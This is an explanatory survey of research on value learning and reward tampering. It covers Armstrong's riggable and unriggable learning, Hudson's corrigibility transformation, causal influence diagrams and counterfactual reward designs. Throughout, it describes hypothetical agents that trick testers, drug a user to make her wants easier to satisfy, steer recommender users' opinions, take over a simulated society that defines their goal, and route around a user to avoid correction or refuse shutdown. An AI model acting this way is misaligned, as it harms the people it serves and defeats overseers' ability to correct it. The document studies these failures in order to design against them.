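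Whether an act counts as wireheading therefore depends on what the designers wanted, as *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (Armstrong, 2019) also concludes. A human tester presses a button if an AI seems to behave well, and the AI tricks the tester into pressing it. If the designers wanted an honest test, this is wireheading. If the tester is a meddlesome government inspector and the designers only wanted the button pressed so that the inspector would leave, the AI has done what they wanted, and this isn't wireheading. The AI tricks the tester in both cases, and whether that wrongs the tester is a separate question.

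Demski and Garrabrant generalise from these cases that "[a]nything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." They relate this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises for the measure. In ordinary life, people whose wants are satisfied are mostly doing well, because most of what they want is good for them. The drug breaks that connection by acting on the wants, which would make this a *causal* failure. Alternatively, the connection may hold for ordinary plans but fail for the very few that score highest, which would make the failure *extremal*. Demski and Garrabrant leave open whether the failure is causal, extremal or something else.

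The choice of remedy depends on this distinction. If the agent corrupts a person's reports or answers, designers can look for evidence that is harder to corrupt, or have the agent give less weight to evidence it has influenced. If the agent changes what the person wants, better evidence doesn't help, and the designers have to decide which of the person's wants should count.

### An agent whose reasoning affects its own goal

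In another of Demski's cases, the incentive returns even though the agent never touches a real person. Suppose designers build an AI to do whatever an idealised human society would decide is best after deliberating under perfect conditions. This utility function is fixed, and it refers to an imaginary society that the AI can't drug. But the AI can't simulate a whole society, so it has to estimate what the society would decide. It is uncertain about its own utility function much as someone can be uncertain about the millionth digit of pi, which is fixed but too hard to work out.

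Now suppose the AI realises that the idealised society would contain an exact copy of the AI. Its members might have worked out that their role is to make decisions about the real world, and built a detailed simulation of it, including the AI, to help them decide. Suppose also that the copy could break out of the simulation and take control of their deliberations.

The AI and its copy run the same program and face what looks to them like the same situation, so they make the same decisions. If the AI decides to take over, its copy takes over the idealised society and makes it endorse values that the real AI can satisfy with little effort. Those values are then the correct output of the real AI's utility function. This turns the easy problem into the hard one, because the AI has manipulated the people who define its goal, even though they exist only in the definition.

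The designers could specify that the idealised society never builds such a simulation, but then the AI's safety would depend on an assumption about what people would do. Demski tentatively suggests that the AI should ignore any influence its choices have on its estimate of its own utility function, and count only its influence on the real world. The society could then build as many copies as it liked. This resembles causal decision theory, which rates an action by what it causes and ignores mere correlations. Demski adds that the picture is a little too clean and probably badly wrong in some respect.

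## Mathematical proofs: when an agent can steer what it learns about its goal

A heating controller can gain by coaxing its resident into saying that 18°C is fine, because the answer makes the easier goal more probable. In a footnote to *Learning What to Value*, Dewey claimed that an agent can't purposefully make any utility function more or less probable if its $P$ obeys the axioms of probability. This would rule out the controller's strategy, but the claim holds only with an extra assumption. Several later proofs concern what an agent can do without that assumption.

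### The assumption behind Dewey's footnote

Someone who thinks a covered coin is 50% likely to show heads can uncover it and become certain. But they can't expect in advance that looking will favour heads, because the chance of moving up to 100% balances the chance of moving down to 0%. For a value learner, the same reasoning gives

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<k}, a)\,P(U \mid h) = P(U \mid h_{<k}, a)$$

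The left side is the probability that the agent expects to give $U$ in the end if it takes action $a$ now. The right side is the probability it gives $U$ now, supposing it takes $a$. The axioms guarantee that the two sides are equal, but not that the right side is the same for every $a$. To guarantee that as well, the agent needs a single joint prior over goals and histories in which the correct utility function doesn't depend on what the agent does.

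The controller meets this condition if its model assumes that the resident had a favourite temperature before the controller was switched on, and that answers are imperfect reports of it. Suppose everyone answers "18°C" to its leading question, whatever temperature they prefer, and its model accounts for this. The answer then carries no information about the resident's favourite, so a probability of 0.9 on 21°C stays at 0.9.

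A controller with the rule "the goal is whatever the resident finally says" doesn't meet the condition, although the rule can look like ordinary learning. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post about the proofs discussed below, gives the example of a coin lying on a rock. Someone who can reach the coin in an hour wants to know which side will be up in two hours. They start at 50% and update on what they see when they get there. The prior and the update are both normal, but the person can also turn the coin over.

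The same post describes a less obvious case, in which an AI wants to learn people's preferences from two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. The AI could follow the rule of investigating which guard is truthful and adopting that guard's answer as its goal once it is 99% sure. If it is 98% sure and expects an inconvenient answer, it gains by ending the investigation, or by forcing the guard to say something else before it reaches 99%. The AI has no chance to do either under the careless rule of immediately asking a random guard and believing the answer, though it may well learn the wrong goal.

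Paul Christiano and Armstrong debated how likely designers are to write a rule that breaks the condition in the comments on *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016), a post about agents that infer a person's goals from behaviour. Christiano thought the condition would usually hold, since anyone modelling how a person's answers depend on what they want would naturally treat those wants as fixed before the agent's first action. Christiano also argued that even a badly wrong model wouldn't lead to this kind of manipulation, because an agent that knows its pressure produced an answer won't treat the answer as evidence, and an agent that doesn't know this has no reason to apply the pressure.

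Armstrong replied that most proposals for value learning violate the condition. For example, if a delivery robot's goal is defined as home delivery whenever the human, when asked, says so, the robot will force the human to say so if it can. Christiano agreed that a rule like this, which tells the agent directly how to update on its observations, would cause the problem, but he doubted that anyone would write one. They disagreed mainly about what engineers will do, which mathematics can't settle.

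### Motivated value selection

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) defines "motivated value selection" as an agent using its present values to influence the values it will learn. In the main example, an agent thinks its correct goal is equally likely to be baking cakes or causing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmer which goal is right, and it already knows the answer will be "cake".

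If the agent asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will remain evenly split, cause three deaths and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it avoids asking. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would ask, even if asking reduced its utility somewhat.

The fault is that the agent knows what it would believe after asking but doesn't believe it yet. Armstrong proposed a requirement called "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change the probability that the agent expects to assign to any utility function:

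$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(U \mid a)\big] = P(U) \quad \text{for every } U \text{ and } a$$

An agent that foresees the answer "cake" must already value cake. As *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* points out, such an agent is in the same position whether it asks or not, so it has no reason to interfere with the person who answers.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues turned these ideas into general definitions and theorems in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). Their reward functions assign a single number to a complete history, so they are utility functions in Dewey's sense. A learning process is any rule that gives a probability $P(R \mid h)$ to each reward function $R$ for every complete history $h$. This deliberately broad definition covers both an agent that asks a programmer and one that writes down its favourite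 goal and then reads it back.

An agent that learns in this way chooses the policy $\pi$, or plan of action, with the highest expected value under Dewey's third rule. This rule scores each history by the goals the agent would hold at the end of it.

The paper's running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier career, so the banker goal $R_B$ yields 10 and the doctor goal $R_D$ yields 1, whichever parent the child asks. All versions of the example use the same learning rule and differ only in the child's prior beliefs about the parents.

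| What the child believes | Expected goal after asking the mother | Expected goal after asking the father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to say banker or doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
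| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

A child with the beliefs in the bottom row chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. The child already knows both answers, and so learns nothing from the conversation.

Armstrong and colleagues define these terms using the average of the reward functions that the agent might end up with, weighted by probability. For a child who thinks both answers are equally likely, the average is $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$, which gives every history 5.5. A process is unriggable if, from any point in the history, the expected average is the same for every policy, and riggable otherwise.

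Uninfluenceable is a stronger property. It requires the goal to be settled by the environment, written $\mu$, which includes how each parent would answer. The agent starts with a prior over environments and learns about its goal only by learning which environment it is in:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

When the parents always agree, there is a fact about which career they favour, and asking either of them reveals it. The expected probability of a goal is then

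$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(\mu)\,P(R \mid \mu)$$

The right side no longer depends on the policy $\pi$, so every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. This step assumes that the environment was already fixed when the agent started to act, an assumption missing from Dewey's footnote.

The middle row of the table is unriggable, but no fact about the parents can determine the child's goal. In one possible environment, the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the child becomes certain of the banker goal, so banker must be the right goal in every environment that is still possible, including this one. If the child instead asks the father and hears "doctor", the same argument makes doctor the right goal in this environment, but banker and doctor can't both be right.

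### What a riggable learner will give up

Now suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever goal the child ends up with, and knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor.

| | Score by the banker goal | Score by the doctor goal | Goal the child adopts | Value the child expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | **9** |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

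Asking the mother scores 1 point less than asking the father under either goal. Under the banker goal, for example, it scores 9 instead of 10. The child asks her anyway, because the father's answer would give the child the doctor goal and a score of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy "sacrifices reward with certainty" if some other policy is guaranteed to do better by every reward function the agent could learn. They prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never does this when it acts optimally. Its expected reward function is the same whatever it does, so a policy that scores worse by every reward function also scores worse overall. An agent with a riggable process can make up for a worse result by switching to a reward function that gives higher scores.

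Some riggable learners make no such sacrifice. Without the 1-point charge, the child loses nothing by asking the mother. The paper proves that a process is riggable *if and only if* some relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling keeps the learning rule but replaces the reward functions that its answers correspond to, in a way that preserves weighted averages. Adding the charge to both careers is one example.

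The proof starts from a point at which two actions, $a$ and $a'$, lead to different average goals, and assigns new scores. Under the goal that $a$ leads to, $a$ scores 1 and $a'$ scores 2. Under the goal that $a'$ leads to, $a$ scores −1 and $a'$ scores 0. So $a'$ now scores one point higher than $a$ under every goal. But the agent scores each action by the goal that action leads to, so it compares 1 for $a$ with 0 for $a'$ and takes $a$.

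The theorem doesn't establish how often a riggable agent will behave this badly with the goals its designers gave it. But it means designers can't ensure a riggable process is safe in general by checking that it behaves well with one set of goals, because the same process could fail with another. In small gridworld runs of the parent example, riggable agents asked pointless questions and avoided useful ones.

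### Reversing a goal without changing its probability

An unriggable agent can't push its expected goal in a favourable direction, but it may still be able to manipulate what it learns. In the paper's chess example, a coin flip decides which side the agent plays. On heads it plays white and gets 1 point if white wins. On tails it plays black and gets 1 point if white doesn't win. Before the flip, the agent can take an action that swaps the two goals, so that it would get the point for losing or drawing as white, or for losing as black.

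The probability of each goal is one half whether or not the agent makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning. Against an equal opponent, and ignoring draws, it might expect 0.5 points without the swap and nearly 1 with it. The agent therefore always tries to lose, although the designers wanted it to try to win with whichever side it got.

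Dewey's footnote doesn't exclude this, because the agent has changed which goal goes with which result of the coin without making any utility function more probable overall. If the coin lands on heads, the goal that white should win has probability 1 without the swap and 0 with it. Tails reverses these probabilities, so the swap's effects cancel only when averaged over both results.

Armstrong had already found a case of this kind in 2015. The agent in the cake example now knows that it can make three of one thing (the easy one) and one of the other (the hard one), but doesn't yet know which is which. It will find out before it acts, so it can plan to make three of the easy one, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the right goal is the hard one, it will make one and score 1. It would therefore avoid the source, even though cake and death remain equally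 probable throughout. If it expected to hear that the right goal was the easy one, it would have a strong incentive to ask.

The 2015 paper responds with a stronger requirement, which has to hold given any fact $F$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(U \mid F, a)\big] = P(U \mid F)$$

The chess swap violates this requirement when $F$ is "the coin lands on heads". Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that satisfied it for every fact, and suspected the requirement might be too strong to be useful.

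In *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, Armstrong (2016) applied the same point to people. Suppose an AI will take its goal from people's answers and thinks the two possible answers are equally likely. It could ask them casually or emphatically, build a robot that rewires them to answer at random, or build one that works out what each person was about to say and rewires them to say the opposite. All of these leave the expected probabilities unchanged. The last would benefit an AI whose users tend to ask for whatever is hardest to provide.

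### When unriggable learning is equivalent to learning a fact

Unriggability is a weaker property than uninfluenceability, but Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable process with the same expected reward function after every history. This process uses a new prior over environments that predicts the same observations as the old one. Both processes give every policy the same value, so they lead to the same optimal behaviour.

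For the child who thinks all four combinations of answers are equally likely, no assignment of banker or doctor to the four environments fits the learning rule, but the theorem allows other reward functions. One solution in the paper's appendix assigns $2R_B$ to the environment where both parents say banker, $2R_D$ to the one where both say doctor, and zero to the two where they disagree. If the mother says banker, the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the average is $R_B$, as the original rule requires.

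So the child behaves exactly like someone learning a fact, but one that no designer of a careers adviser would have had in mind. In this version, a career matters twice as much when the parents agree on it, and nothing matters when they disagree.

In some cases the proof also has to enlarge the set of environments. Suppose both parents write down their answers, and the child picks a parent, then sees both notes but follows only the chosen parent's. The child then knows what each parent thinks, so the four ordinary environments leave nothing to average over. The proof adds twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written, and gives all sixteen equal weight. The impossible ones cancel out, so the child still predicts the right observations.

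The theorem also covers the chess process, because that process is unriggable. So there is an uninfluenceable process for which swapping the goals is also the best policy, defined over environments in which the swap can change how the coin lands. Proving that a process is uninfluenceable is therefore reassuring only if its environments could really occur and the goal is settled by the fact the designers care about.

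### The envelope

Armstrong and colleagues also give a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which they introduce with three instructions to a new agent. The first is to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago. An agent that follows this properly can't influence its goal, because the function is already written. The second is to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain an hour from now. This is highly riggable, since the agent can write the function itself.

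The third instruction is to maximise what the envelope *would have* contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own note inside, but it can't learn from that note what would otherwise have been there. The goal is again a fact the agent can't control, even though that fact concerns the future.

In formal terms, the designers choose a default policy $\pi_0$. For each environment, they consider the histories that this policy would have produced and apply the original learning rule to those:

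$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\,P(R \mid h)$$

If the default is to ask the mother, the child's goal is whatever she would have said. A child who already knows that she would say banker can start on banking without asking her, and gains nothing by going to the father instead. But the designers could also have made asking the father the default, and the child would then have become a doctor. The construction prevents the agent from choosing its own goal, but the designers still have to choose a good default.

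For Ruth, the woman in the drug example, a suitable goal might be to satisfy the wants she would have had if the agent had never existed. Drugging her doesn't change those wants, so the agent has no reason to do it. But Everitt and Hutter, who treat the same construction as a causal design, point out that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it under the default policy. If Ruth first heard about the bakery job through the agent, her wish to take it might not count.

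### Goals that refer to people

The proofs assume that the learning rule has a precise meaning. If the rule is "ask a parent", the designers have to specify what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues connect this with the symbol grounding problem, which is how to link a symbol inside a machine to the thing it stands for, and they don't try to solve it in the paper. Human manipulation makes the problem harder, because "asking" has to include a fair question and exclude a threat, and people disagree about cases in between.

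The theorems also concern how an agent learns its goal, and an agent can learn a bad goal without manipulating the learning process. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines a reward function that counts how often the agent's human teacher smiles. If the agent's actions don't affect the probability of this goal, the process is unriggable, but the agent still has a strong reason to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. The commenter concludes that the term "uninfluenceable" suggests more than the mathematical property guarantees, and that researchers need further conditions to keep the agent from planning to alter the teacher's mind.

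Ruth's later-wants agent raises the same difficulty. Its designers could describe it as learning which of Ruth's wants to satisfy from how she ends up, which makes it riggable, because the drug changes what it learns. They could also describe it as having one fixed goal, to satisfy whatever Ruth finally wants. It then has nothing to learn about its goal, so it is trivially uninfluenceable. The agent drugs Ruth whichever description they use.

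A footnote in *Pitfalls* acknowledges that any learning process can be collapsed into a single reward function by averaging over the goals it would assign to each history, and that nobody can tell from the result whether the process was riggable. The proofs are therefore useful for checking a learning rule once the designers have separated the evidence about the goal from the goal itself, but they don't show how to separate the two when both involve the same person.

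An uninfluenceable learner with a good goal may still treat people badly to learn about that goal. Everitt and Hutter give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. The interrogation doesn't change what the user wants, and it may be the quickest way to find out.

### Correction at run time

Designers who expect to make mistakes will want to change the agent's goal while it is running. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process that allows this will almost certainly be riggable, since the agent can affect whether people change the goal and how they change it. An uninfluenceable process avoids this, but the designers have to get a great deal exactly right before they switch the agent on. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" and easier to modify.

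Armstrong had proposed a different approach in 2015, which is to compensate the agent for each change of goal. When the designers replace $u$ with $v$, the agent's new utility becomes

$$v - \mathbb{E}(v \mid \text{changed}) + \mathbb{E}(u \mid \text{not changed})$$

Suppose the agent expects 60 points if it keeps its old goal $u$ and 90 if it gets the new goal $v$. After the change, it receives its score on $v$, minus 90, plus 60. It expects 60 either way, so it gains nothing by blocking the change or by provoking it. The paper proves that such an agent pursues only $u$ until the change and $v$ afterwards. One drawback is that before the change it will sacrifice any amount of $v$ for a tiny gain in $u$, even if it knows the change is coming.

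Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proved that designers can convert a very wide class of goals into versions that accept corrections sent through designated channels. In one example, an agent crossing a grid to reach a target may receive a shutdown request on the way. It can refuse the request, or first take a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. The scores below are invented to illustrate the method.

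| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target, refuse shutdown | **10** | 10 |
| Go straight to the target, accept shutdown | 5 | **10.1** |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The designers first let the agent refuse requests without penalty, which makes the detour to the button pointless. They then score every plan as if the agent were going to refuse, whether it does or not, and add a small bonus for accepting. The agent receives this score at the moment it chooses, and later rewards don't affect its choice, so it has no reason to keep itself running. Its best plan is to go straight to the target and shut down if asked.

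Hudson's theorem covers any goal that doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself, and under the theorem's assumptions, converting the goal doesn't reduce performance. The conversion gives the agent no reason to avoid blocking corrections when doing so has no downside for the agent, so designers need to give interference at least a slight downside.

The transformation also keeps the original ranking of plans, apart from the decision to accept or refuse a correction. This is useful when the original goal is sound. But if the goal is to satisfy whatever Ruth ends up wanting, the transformed agent still prefers to drug her. It would stop if she told it to, but once drugged, she has no wish to tell it to stop.

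## Causal diagrams: which designs remove the incentive, and on what assumptions

Hudson's transformation leaves the drug plan in place because the agent's actions can still affect its score through what Ruth later wants. A causal influence diagram shows such connections as a graph of a decision, the goal behind it and whatever lies between them. Designers can use it to look for bad incentives before they build anything.

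### Reading a diagram

A square marks a decision by the agent, a diamond marks the quantity it maximises, and a circle marks anything else that matters. A solid arrow means that one thing can directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the example of a system that recommends posts and scores a point for each click. It can earn clicks by two routes:

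$$\text{posts} \to \text{clicks} \qquad\qquad \text{posts} \to \text{opinions} \to \text{clicks}$$

The designers want only the direct route, where users click on posts that already interest them. On the other route, the posts change users' opinions, which makes their clicks more predictable.

The paper proves that an agent can have an incentive to influence something only if arrows lead from its decision to that thing and from that thing to its goal. A recommender would therefore have no incentive to change a user's opinions if no arrows led from the posts to the opinions, since it couldn't change them, or if none led from the opinions to the clicks, since changing them wouldn't improve its score.

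"Incentive" has an exact meaning here. Let $U$ be the clicks and $O$ the user's opinions. Take the recommender's best decision, keep all its other effects, and swap in the opinions that some other decision $d$ would have produced. The recommender has an incentive to control $O$ if, for every best policy, some such swap changes the expected score:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{O_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

Suppose a recommender's best choice is a football post, which a calm user clicks 30% of the time and an angry user clicks 45% of the time. If some other post would have made a calm user angry, then keeping the football post but giving the user that angry mood raises expected clicks from 0.30 to 0.45, so the recommender has an incentive to influence the user's mood.

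The rule can show that a design removes the incentive, but not that the incentive exists. An arrow means only that one variable *may* affect another, and in a particular case it may have no effect. Everitt and Hutter give the example of an agent whose reward function already awards the maximum everywhere. The diagram has a path through the reward function, but the agent has nothing to gain by changing it. A missing arrow is a much stronger claim, and the conclusion is only as good as the evidence that the arrow is really absent. Diagrams also can't show which of two incentives is stronger.

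If every path from a piece of information to the goal passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that information is to make it more informative. For example, a blood test result helps a patient only through the treatment the doctor then chooses, so the doctor gains from making the test more accurate, but not from making the result look better.

This notation makes Ruth's two agents easy to tell apart. For the later-wants agent, arrows run from its action to her final wants and from there to its score. The present-wants agent's score depends on wants she had before it acted, which its action can't affect because no arrow runs backwards in time. More recently, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies the notation to the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows.

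### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and Hutter expanded their paper on reward tampering in 2021, with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna as co-authors. Their main example is a small board on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it receives

$$\theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

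Each $\theta$ is a setting of +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, but by mistake the agent starts with settings that reward rocks instead. Two squares each flip one setting when the agent steps on them. The user stands on another square and corrects both settings if the agent passes.

The paper works out what the best policy is for three agents. The scores below assume a supply of one diamond and two rocks.

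| Agent | What it does about the settings | What it gathers | Score by the settings it ends with | Score by the correct settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward-maximiser | Changes both to +1 | Rocks and diamond | 3 | −1 |
| Foresees its own change of goal | Avoids the user and the setting squares | Rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Ignores its own change of goal | Neither avoids the user nor touches the setting squares | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

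The standard agent adds up the rewards it will receive, so a path runs from its action through the settings to its score. The other two are current-reward-function agents. They score each predicted state $S_t$ with the settings $\theta_k$ they hold at decision time $k$, not the settings $\theta_t$ that will be in force at time $t$. Their actions cannot change $\theta_k$, because it is already fixed when they act. This design kept the heating controller from overwriting its own utility function.

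The settings can still affect the score indirectly, by changing what the agent does later:

$$\text{action now} \to \text{later settings} \to \text{later actions} \to \text{rocks and diamonds} \to \text{score}$$

The foreseeing agent takes this path into account. If the user corrected its settings, its later self would clear the rocks out of the goal area. That outcome is bad by its present settings, so it goes around the user. This is the "realistic" agent from the earlier theorems about self-modification, and the path shows why it resists correction.

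The ignoring agent plans as if its present self will choose every later action, which removes the path from the causal diagram. It sets off to collect rocks, crosses the user's square because it is on the way, where the user corrects it, and collects diamonds from then on. This is the "ignorant" agent that might damage its own code by accident, and the same indifference to being modified makes it easy to correct. But it has no reason to seek correction either, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would go on collecting rocks.

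Engineers may end up with a foreseeing agent or an ignoring one without choosing between them. Everitt and Hutter cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, a training method that learns from the actions an agent actually takes next, produce foreseeing agents. Q-learning, which learns as if the best action will always follow, may produce ignoring ones.

The result for the foreseeing agent requires three assumptions, each corresponding to missing arrows in the causal diagram. The settings must be private, meaning they affect the world only through the agent's actions. They must carry no information about how the world will develop. The score must depend on the state of the world and not on the later settings themselves. The result for the ignoring agent requires only the first and third assumptions. If the settings aren't private, the agent might change them to convince others that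 it will cooperate. If they are informative, a foreseeing agent might change them to see how the user reacts. Hudson adds that an early algorithm for ignoring interruptions, by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong, requires a model of the world that leaves out both the agent and the shutdown signal.

These assumptions are reasonable for two numbers in a computer's memory, but they don't fit a person in the same role. Ruth's later-wants agent never changes its scoring function, so it satisfies both forms of the current-reward-function design. But the path from its action through her wants to its score is still intact. Even the ignoring agent would drug her, because it ignores only changes to its own program.

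### Direct learning

Direct learning has no adjustable settings. The agent treats the right reward function as a hidden fact, $\theta_*$, and uses the user's words and behaviour as evidence about it. The agent is therefore a value learner with an uninfluenceable goal, as defined in the previous section. On the board, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. If the designers added an unreliable source, the agent would not update on its information.

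Every path from the user's answers to the score passes through the agent's later actions. The rule about evidence therefore implies that the agent can gain by making the answers more informative but not by making them more convenient. This conclusion assumes that the diagram lacks several arrows, most of which exist when the user is a real person.

| Missing arrow | How a person supplies it | What the agent can then gain |
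|---|---|---|
| From the agent's action to the user's preferences | The drug changes what Ruth wants | Easier wants to satisfy |
| From the user's answers to the world | When Ruth says she is happy with the agent, her sister stops looking for a replacement | Whatever follows from the answer, true or not |
| From the user's preferences to the world | Ruth wants to be a nurse, so she is out at classes on weekday evenings | Information about Ruth that helps it predict events |
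| From the user's answers to the score | The designers award a point for each favourable answer | More favourable answers |

The first arrow is absent by definition, because direct learning assumes that the right reward function is already settled. A designer can make this true by specifying Ruth's present wants, but this has the drawback already described for the present-wants agent. If the designer means her wants at the end, the arrow and the incentive are both present.

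The arrow from answers to the world creates a different problem, in which Ruth's wants stay the same and the agent learns nothing false. Christiano's argument that an agent gains nothing by pressing someone for an answer holds only if answers do nothing but inform the agent. But people act on what they have said, and others act on it too. If a coaxed "yes" keeps the agent in the house for another year, the agent gains even though it gives the answer no weight as evidence.

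Without the arrows, the agent still has a reason to get information, so Everitt and Hutter's worry about forceful interrogation still applies. The agent may also dismiss a valid correction as uninformative if it has the wrong model of how answers relate to preferences. The designers have to supply that model, because the agent never observes $\theta_*$ and so can't learn the relationship from experience.

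Programmers can also build the wrong agent by accident. An obvious way to code a direct learner is to estimate $\theta_*$ from the evidence so far and score future plans with that estimate. Everitt and Hutter warn that this produces the ignoring agent instead. A direct learner has to judge plans by what it will later have learned, as the sandwich drone had to.

### Counterfactual reward functions

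The envelope construction removes the need to tell the agent how answers relate to preferences. Its causal diagram includes most variables twice, once with the values they actually take and once with the values they would have taken under the default policy, which Everitt and Hutter call the "safe" policy. The agent scores *actual* states using the reward settings from the *hypothetical* world.

To evaluate a plan, the agent first predicts how the world and the user's updates would unfold. From these it infers hidden facts about the user, such as what the user intends. Given those facts, it works out which settings the user would have chosen if the agent had followed the safe policy from the start, and applies those settings to the plan's outcome. On the board, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has already learned how the user behaves can predict that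 this would have led the user to choose the diamond settings, and go straight to the diamonds.

Everitt and Hutter's result again needs the three assumptions about private, uninformative settings and a score based on states. The agent can learn the user's habits from data if the same causes work in the same way in both worlds. This is plausible for a square that always resets two numbers. But the agent sees only how Ruth develops in its company, never how she would have developed under the safe policy. It could compare her with other people, but it might then attribute their wants to her. The designers also need a safe policy that leaves her alone, and a policy of having the machine come to stand beside her and wait may not do that.

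A counterfactual agent may ignore real changes of mind. Everitt and Hutter therefore suggest combining it with the ignoring design, so that the agent doesn't resist if the user changes the learning process itself. If the counterfactuals went wrong, the user could switch the agent to obeying its current settings.

### Indifference

Counterfactual reward functions belong to a wider family of "indifference" methods, which make an agent respond to an event without giving it a reason to bring the event about. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates them with a robot at a concert venue. At the door, the robot gives wristbands to people it thinks are over 18, and later it serves at the bar. It gains 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. It also loses 1 point for asking for ID. A human rechecks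 1% of people at the door, corrects any mistakes and deducts 1 point from the robot for each.

Half of the visitors are adults, and a visitor's appearance correctly indicates whether they are under age two times in three. When a visitor looks too young, the robot expects 0 points if it refuses a wristband. If it hands one over, it is fined only if the visitor is under age and the human checks, which happens with probability $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.01$, or about 0.7%. Otherwise it makes a sale. The expected score for handing one over is about 0.99, so the robot gives everybody a wristband.

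The "policy counterfactual" replaces the event "has a wristband" with "would have a wristband if the robot had asked everyone for ID". Only adults would have one in that case, whatever the robot actually does at the door. Serving the young-looking visitor is now worth $\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{2}{3} = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the robot refuses both the wristband and the drink. Asking everyone for ID would be a poor policy to follow, but here it is used only to define the event.

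This method doesn't let people steer the agent by what they do in the actual world. Armstrong and O'Rourke offer the "causal counterfactual" to allow this. It counts drinks only for the 1% of visitors whom the human rechecks. The robot can't affect whom the human picks or tell in advance who it will be, so it treats every visitor as someone who might be rechecked.

The causal counterfactual works at the concert because the robot can't change anyone's age. It would fail if a random inspector asked Ruth what she wanted, since the agent could have drugged her before the inspector came. Armstrong and O'Rourke's definition excludes that case by requiring events whose probability the agent can't affect. A designer would therefore first have to find a fact about Ruth as fixed as her date of birth.

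*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) gives a more general recipe, in which the agent learns an accurate model of the world but plans with an edited copy. Designers can always make an agent indifferent to something by editing the copy. In the extreme case, they delete every goal, which makes the agent indifferent to everything and useless. The difficulty is removing the unwanted path while keeping the agent useful.

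### Leaving gains through the human out of the score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, bring many of these designs under one definition. The designers pick out a part of the world, $Z$, that the agent should not use as a means to its goal. The paper calls $Z$ "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example. The agent scores an action $a$ as if it had all its usual effects except those on $Z$, which develops as it would have after a default action $\bar a$:

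$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\big]$$

In the paper's example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent, with the person's position as $Z$, scores the short way as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way.

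If the person falls in for some other reason, the path-specific agent does take the short way, because the new position is now its starting point. The paper tests an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time and so sometimes pushes the person in by accident. The agent then takes the short way, and its average reward rises from 1 to 1.43. This flexibility is usually desirable, according to the paper, but it looks worse when $Z$ is what Ruth wants. An agent that got her addicted by mistake would take the addiction as its new starting point and supply the drug.

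The designers also have to choose the default. The most principled option is to simulate how Ruth's wants would develop under a trusted policy. A simpler option is to use a rule for how wants normally change, and the simplest is to hold them at their present value. The default must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns. Current-reward-function agents are an example of holding $Z$ fixed. Counterfactual reward functions and decoupled feedback, which asks the user about an action other than the one the agent took, are examples of using a trusted policy.

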